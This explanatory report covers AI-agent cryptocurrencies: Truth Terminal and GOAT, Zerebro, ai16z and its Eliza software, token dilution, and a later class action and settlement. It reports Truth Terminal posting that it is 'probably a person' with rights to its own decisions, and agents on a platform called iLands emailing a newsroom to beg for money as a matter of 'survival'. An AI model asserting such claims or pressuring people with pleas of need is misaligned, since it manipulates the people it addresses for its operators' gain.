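A few weeks later, Ayrey seems to have overstated what the bot could do. He said it had created a website for GOAT and co-registered the domain name. Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website* reported that the bot had done neither. The registration relied on Ayrey's two-factor authentication, a login check that requires a second proof of identity, and a person then had to fix a fault with the domain company. Before the fix, a hacker apparently took over the site and used it to steal from visitors. Protos' article is openly mocking and includes no logs, so the model may have attempted some of the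 steps, but it clearly couldn't finish the job without help.

### Competing interpretations

Steve Newman thought this was a story about crypto rather than AI, featuring a bot that people had coached into saying silly things. Everything known about the wallet supports him, since the bot created no coin, made no trades and got its funds as gifts. "Coached" is fair for the training and the prompts, but there's no evidence that Ayrey dictated the posts. The reaction to the spelling mistake also counts against Newman's view. If people sold GOAT when they stopped believing in its AI author, then the AI was a large part of what they had bought, even if it had decided little.

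Andreessen presents the bot as having negotiated for itself. In the July thread, it proposed a token that only people who had engaged with it enough could buy, and Andreessen called its terms "acceptable". Quite possibly, no human thought of that condition. But Ayrey was choosing the replies, and the negotiation included a stipend for him. The Blockworks timeline guesses that he also nudged the bot towards Andreessen. International Business Times reports that the bot announced its token plan before Andreessen paid, so the grant can't have given it the idea, although Horowitz and Andreessen's podcast page says the grant "sparked" the bot's ambition to launch a token.

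Fabian Stelzer, an AI researcher who founded the agent-building platform Glif, compared the public to "an audience wanting to suspend their disbelief". He told Walker that today's models are "kind of dead" when they aren't responding to a prompt and don't want anything. He saw some value in the pretence, as practice for a time when such agents might be real. His comparison explains why people could know about Ayrey's role and still enjoy the show. It fits the traders less well, because those who sold over one misspelled word seem to have believed until then that they knew who was writing.

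Shanahan and Singler call the episode a vivid illustration of hyperstition, a term from the philosopher Nick Land's circle for a fiction that helps to make itself real. The events fit that description closely, since the bot wrote that it would bring Goatseus Maximus into existence, a reader made a coin with that name, and belief in the story drove up the price. This reading doesn't require the AI to have intended anything. But a memecoin is an easy prophecy to fulfil, because GOAT cost under $2 to issue, according to CoinDesk, and its price depended on what people believed. Pirate Wires reports that people made thousands of coins in the bot's honour, and very few became famous. Hyperstition describes how GOAT succeeded but doesn't explain why so many similar stories failed.

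Lazar agrees with the sceptics that the bot wasn't autonomous, and calls Ayrey "the agent's agent", but he still takes the episode as a warning. Before GOAT took off, Truth Terminal had an exchange with another AI account, Fi, which already had a coin, and swarms of bots on X were looking for popular memes and promoting coins based on them. Lazar thinks these interactions helped cause GOAT's rise, and that markets full of AI agents could produce sudden crashes that nobody can predict by studying one agent at a time. He thinks limits on how fast or when agents may trade would be hard to enforce, so he favours more open research and learning from small shocks.

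His account of GOAT shows that the bots were present, but not how much of the buying they caused. The warning rests more on what agents would soon be able to do, such as operate a computer, than on what Truth Terminal did. Kevin Munger, a political scientist who also spoke to Walker, drew the simpler lesson that people will use such tools "to convince people to send their owners money". He wasn't accusing Ayrey of anything illegal. Of all these readings, Munger's assumes the least about the AI, since it doesn't require any autonomy, and it fits well with the evidence about who controlled the wallet.

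### The Truth Collective

Lazar also expected legal trouble. The law treats an AI agent as software that somebody operates, and he asked whether that would still make sense for an agent that had supported itself for years with its own money. Ayrey responded by announcing a foundation in January 2025 to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property. Pirate Wires reports that the foundation lets the bot enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. This is apparently the same body that Walker calls the Truth Collective. Under Ayrey's plan, it will be a non-profit that owns the bot's assets until AIs can own property themselves.

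Ayrey described this as a temporary measure, similar to a guardianship or conservatorship. According to CoinGape, he assembled a council of "highly ethical humans" to serve as the bot's agents, advocates and training data. A guardian normally acts for someone whose interests exist independently, but this council would help form the wishes it represents. Following those wishes could also be awkward, since the bot has repeatedly offered Ayrey all its memecoin money.

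Truth Terminal has posted that it is "probably a person" and should have the right to its own voice, to make its own decisions and to "tokenise" itself. Ayrey points out that it has also claimed to be a forest, a god and Ayrey himself. Such inconsistent claims are poor evidence of personhood, and the public sees only those Ayrey approves.

None of these steps made Truth Terminal a legal person. A foundation can own a wallet because the law recognises the foundation, and people have to act on its behalf. In October 2025, Walker still described the non-profit as something yet to happen, and it is unclear whether Ayrey had finished setting it up by 2026. Even if he had, the property would have belonged to the non-profit rather than to the bot.

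## What became of ai16z and the other agent tokens?

Truth Terminal never made a trade or issued a coin, but within three weeks of GOAT's launch, other people were selling tokens by claiming that their AIs could. Some claimed more than others. Fartcoin used an AI only for its joke, while Zerebro's developer said that his agent had created its own coin. Virtuals ran a platform where customers could launch agents with tokens attached. People who bought the ai16z token were backing an investment fund run by an AI.

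### Fartcoin, Zerebro and Virtuals

Fartcoin was based on Truth Terminal's fart jokes and did not depend on what an AI could do. An unidentified person launched it on pump.fun in October 2024, and by 19 December it was worth more than $1 billion, according to McGrath's *Ew* (2024). Its price had nearly doubled that week, while holders of other memecoins were selling heavily. Wylie Aronow, a Fartcoin holder who co-founded the crypto company Yuga Labs, called it the "easiest AI token for a normie to grok". GOAT had by then lost more than 60 percent of its peak value.

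Zerebro openly imitated Truth Terminal. *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (Yu, 2024) describes a model fine-tuned on conversations scraped from the Infinite Backrooms and on what the paper calls "schizophrenic responses". The agent posted on X and other networks, and stored its exchanges in a database so it could look up related ones before writing. The paper lists an OpenAI model as its second author.

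Yu's boldest claim is that Zerebro made its own coin. He gave the agent a wallet with a little SOL in it and a program that lets a model operate a computer through the screen. By his account, the agent filled in pump.fun's form, submitted the transaction and then promoted the coin, which soon reached a market value of $13 million. That would go well beyond anything Truth Terminal did, although a person still set the task. Yu's account of the launch includes no log of the agent's steps. The paper's sample code for the memory would also fail as printed, because it sets up a database for lists of 768 numbers and the OpenAI model specified produces lists of 1,536, though this may only be a mistake in the write-up.

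In February 2026, a buyer named Jonathan Beckwith filed a class action against Yu and his co-founder, Agustín Cortes. In *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026), he alleges that the two never built a working autonomous agent, that they used a network of their own wallets to make the market look busy while they sold tokens that had cost them nothing, and that Yu staged his own death as the price collapsed. Beckwith pleads most of this "on information and belief", meaning he believes it but does not claim to know it first-hand.

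The founders had also announced a launchpad, a site where anyone could create an agent without writing code. Each agent would have its own token, which would trade against Zerebro's, so interest in any agent would create demand for the founders' coin. Beckwith alleges that this site never existed either. Virtuals did run a launchpad for agents and their tokens. The business is attractive because the platform can profit whichever agents succeed.

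The craze peaked around New Year 2025. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025) puts the combined market value of projects that had built agents with the Eliza software at more than $20 billion on 1 January. That figure counts each project's entire value, including anything unrelated to its agents, so it greatly overstates what the agents were worth.

### What ai16z promised

The AI16Z token went on sale on the Solana blockchain on 24 October 2024. Its name parodied a16z, Andreessen Horowitz's short name, and the agent in charge was called Marc AIndreessen. The project was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a type of group that keeps its money in a shared crypto wallet and lets holders of its token vote on how to use it. The term predates the AI-agent craze, and "autonomous" refers to computer code that carries out the group's rules.

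According to CoinDesk (2024), ai16z told buyers that an AI agent made all of the fund's decisions and that the fund aimed to overtake a16z. Token holders would be able to influence the agent. *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement* (Castro, 2026) reports that holders could propose and vote on investments and on buybacks, in which a project buys its own tokens to support the price. These promises were hard to combine, because if the AI really made every decision, the votes could only be advice.

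Ai16z was one of the "memefunds" that people set up through a Solana site called Daos.fun. The Block's *Competing AI agent tokens within ai16z community cause debate as prices whipsaw* notes that the market value of such a fund's tokens often differed sharply from the value of the fund's holdings. Someone who pays $10 for a token backed by $1 of investments is betting mainly that another buyer will pay more, and even a brilliant manager, human or AI, would struggle to make up the difference.

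### How the Eliza software works

Shaw Walters, the founder of ai16z, also led the development of Eliza, the open-source software behind the agent. Eliza dates from July 2024, three months before the token. Developers can use it to connect language models from several companies to social networks and crypto wallets.

Each agent starts with a character file. This is a text file that sets out the agent's backstory, personality, writing style and knowledge, and names the language model it should use. A central program called the runtime then repeats a loop:

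1. A "client", the part of the software that connects to a site such as X or Discord, passes a new message to the runtime.
2. The runtime searches the agent's memory for related material. Small programs called providers add current information, such as the time or the contents of the wallet.
3. The runtime combines all this with the character file into a prompt. The model writes a reply and, where one fits, picks an action from a list.
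4. Ordinary code carries out the action, which might be generating an image or swapping one token for another.
5. Other small programs, called evaluators, pick out facts and progress towards goals and save them to memory for the next round.

Developers add abilities through plug-ins. The Solana plug-in gives the agent access to a wallet and has a separate action for trading on behalf of a DAO. It also scores how far to trust a token and the person recommending it, and calculates how much SOL to spend at low, medium or high conviction. A fund could use such scores to let holders' tips influence its agent without giving holders control. In the paper's example of a token swap, the software stops if the trust score is below a set minimum. The printed example ends with this check and has no line that makes a trade, presumably because the developers shortened it.

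This differed from Truth Terminal, whose model could only write text for Ayrey to approve. Gao and colleagues list "human-in-the-loop" support (a way for a person to step in) among Eliza's features, but their example token swap runs without anyone's approval. An operator could connect an Eliza agent to an account and a wallet and leave it running.

### Did an AI run the fund?

The Eliza software could post, reply, remember and send transactions without anyone approving each step, but that doesn't prove Marc AIndreessen ran the fund that way. The developers stress that every part of Eliza is "under the full control of its user". Whoever ran the agent could rewrite its character file, lower the trust threshold or make a trade by hand, and the blockchain would record the same kind of transaction each time.

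According to Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, Protos reported on 30 October 2024, six days after the launch, that people were operating the agent. Anyone who bought at the January peak could have known this, just as GOAT's buyers could have known that Ayrey filtered the posts.

The developers' own paper, published in January 2025 when the token's price was at its peak, also gives reasons for doubt. The developers describe an agent that can plan and act "without human intervention" as the ultimate goal, and place Eliza between the first and second of three stages towards it. They tested Eliza on GAIA, a set of questions that are simple for people but require web browsing and other tools. Three Eliza agents voting on each answer got 19 percent right, compared with 29 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 49 percent for the best system in the comparison. The developers also admit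 that Eliza was poorly suited to routine jobs such as regularly summarising data from several sources, which a fund manager would need to do constantly.

Neither the paper nor the reporting on the later lawsuit describes a single investment that Marc AIndreessen chose and made alone. Own Your Mind says that the voting system promised to token holders had not launched, but it is an anonymous scorecard and so a weak source. ai16z appears to have had working agent software and a fund, but no public proof that the software was managing the fund.

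### The two Eliza coins

Walters upset many of his followers in November 2024. On 9 November he wrote that ai16z wasn't going to issue a coin for its Eliza character but that other developers were welcome to. Unknown developers issued one a week later, and by 19 November it was worth about $50 million. That day Walters released an Eliza coin of his own. It passed $80 million within an hour, and the earlier coin fell by about 87 percent.

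Walters called the new coin "essential" because it would give Eliza an identity separate from ai16z, and he offered holders of the old coin 10 percent of the new supply. The project described the new coin as "not an ai16z project", so it did not strictly break the promise of 9 November. That distinction meant little to people who had bought the first coin because Walters seemed to approve of it. The 2026 lawsuit also alleged that he had been working on his own coin for at least two weeks, and that a wallet linked to an ai16z partner known as "Logan" had sold its holdings just before the announcement.

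### The rise, the fall and the new token

AI16Z's value still rose more than eightfold in the six weeks after the quarrel. The later values in the table come from *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's X* (Squiffs) and *ElizaOS Token Collapses After Treasury-Draining Lawsuit Settlement* (Le, 2026).

| Date | Market value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2024 | $80 million | Claim Depot |
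| 19 November 2024 | over $300 million | CoinDesk |
| 2 January 2025 (peak) | $2.6 billion | Claim Depot |
| March 2025 | about $210 million | Claim Depot, from a fall of 92 percent |
| Late August 2025 | $100 million | Squiffs |
| 6 August 2026 (new token) | $2.15 million | Le |

Other reports put the peak at $2.4 billion or $2.5 billion. Large holders began selling the next day, according to the lawsuit, and by 11 January the most successful trader had made $39 million.

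Andreessen Horowitz then demanded a new name. Walters announced on 26 January that the project would become ElizaOS, and two days later Chris Dixon, who works for the firm's crypto arm, said on a podcast that the old name had caused "a little bit of confusion". The project also began presenting itself as a platform for building agents, with less emphasis on the AI-run fund that buyers had paid for.

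Such a platform depended heavily on access to social networks. In August 2025, Walters's company, Eliza Labs, sued X for removing its accounts. Eliza Labs alleged that X had spent the summer extracting technical information about agents from the company while preparing a competing product.

In October 2025 the project began replacing AI16Z with a new token, ELIZAOS. Holders had 90 days to exchange each old token for six new ones, and the large exchanges converted their customers' tokens automatically. If everyone converted, the 1.1 billion old tokens would become 6.6 billion new ones. The project created 11 billion, which is 67 percent more. MEXC, a crypto exchange, wrongly gives the increase in supply as 40 percent, which is the share of the new total that did not go to existing holders.

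Someone who had owned 1 percent of the supply before the increase owned 0.6 percent after it. At the project's August value of $100 million, tokens worth $40 million on paper would have gone to other people. The lawsuit alleges that private investors got 15 percent of the supply, the team and other contributors got 10 percent, and entities that the defendants controlled got the rest of the added tokens. It also alleges that the dilution was not publicly disclosed beforehand. Shareholders usually have some say when a company issues new shares to investors and staff. ai16z was meant to govern itself by voting, but Own Your Mind reports that its holders had no formal vote on the increase.

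### The class action

In April 2026 Gorka Pikabea, a buyer who lives in Spain, filed a class action against Walters, Eliza Labs, the DAO and Sebastian Quinn-Watson in the federal court for the Southern District of New York (case 1:26-cv-3238). Reports date the filing from 16 to 22 April. The most likely date is 20 April, which Claim Depot gives for both the filing and the end of the period the case covered. Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* confirms that the period was meant to run up to the filing, but dates both to 21 April.

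Pikabea's main accusation was that the defendants had sold the fund as one run by an autonomous agent while they operated it by hand. He also argued that they had used Andreessen Horowitz's reputation without permission. The suit attributes the token's early jump to $80 million to a single post in which Marc Andreessen acknowledged the project. Andreessen had given Truth Terminal $50,000 three months before, so some buyers may well have thought that he was backing this AI too, even though a name like "Marc AIndreessen" is plainly a joke and a fund that promises to overtake a16z is presenting itself as a competitor.

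The complaint relied on New York and California laws against deceptive business practices and false advertising, and also alleged negligent misrepresentation and unjust enrichment. It made no claim under federal securities law, which is a little surprising because putting money into a fund and expecting its manager to make a profit comes much closer to meeting the Howey test than buying GOAT did.

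According to a community update from ElizaOS, a core developer known as Odilitime considered the suit meritless and said the team had code to prove it had built everything it had committed to. Such code would be good evidence that the software was real, but weaker evidence against Pikabea's accusations, because working agent software would look the same whether the agent or Walters chose the investments. Records of the agent's decisions, matched to the fund's transactions, would have been better evidence.

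The two sides settled before any court ruled on the claims. On 4 August 2026, Walters announced that the project had given a group of holders "the rest of the treasury and all the money we had". He called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project couldn't afford to fight it. That reason is believable, but it would apply whether the case was weak or strong. The amount and the number of holders who shared it were not public at the time. According to the suit, at least 3,945 wallets had losses.

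Walters wrote, "The token is dead. Completely," as quoted in The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). He ruled out buybacks and further support, and said the foundation behind the token was closing. He also said he had once had $25 million in his wallet, had never sold his AI16Z and now owned no tokens. As Castro notes, the suit's insider-trading allegations mostly concerned other people's wallets, so they could be true even if Walters made nothing.

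The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the token's remaining value at about $305,000, while Le valued ELIZAOS at $2.15 million two days after the announcement. The smaller figure probably refers to old AI16Z tokens that were never exchanged for ELIZAOS. The exchange had closed by 22 April, according to ElizaOS (2026). Even holders who exchanged their tokens lost nearly everything. Someone who spent $1,000 on AI16Z at its peak price of $2.47 would have about 2,400 ELIZAOS after the exchange, worth about 47 cents if Le's figure covers all 11 billion tokens.

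Walters kept the rights to the Eliza software. On the day he declared the token dead, he was also raising money to develop Eliza further and looking for partners in robotics. Token holders had helped make Eliza famous, but he offered them no stake in the new venture.

### Munger's forecast

In October 2025, Munger told Walker that people would use bots like Truth Terminal to get money out of others. The agent tokens had arguably already proved him right, and a more literal example appeared within a year. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from AI agents on a platform called iLands. Most offered articles or odd services, and the agents stressed how badly they needed the money. One called Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20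 and described finding work as a matter of survival. Munger was right that people would use bots to get money, since software can't own money and any payment would have to end up with a person or a company. He also expected cybercriminals to lead the way, but these agents said openly that they were AIs. Emails to one newsroom don't show how common the practice is, and Yun's had not yet brought in an order.
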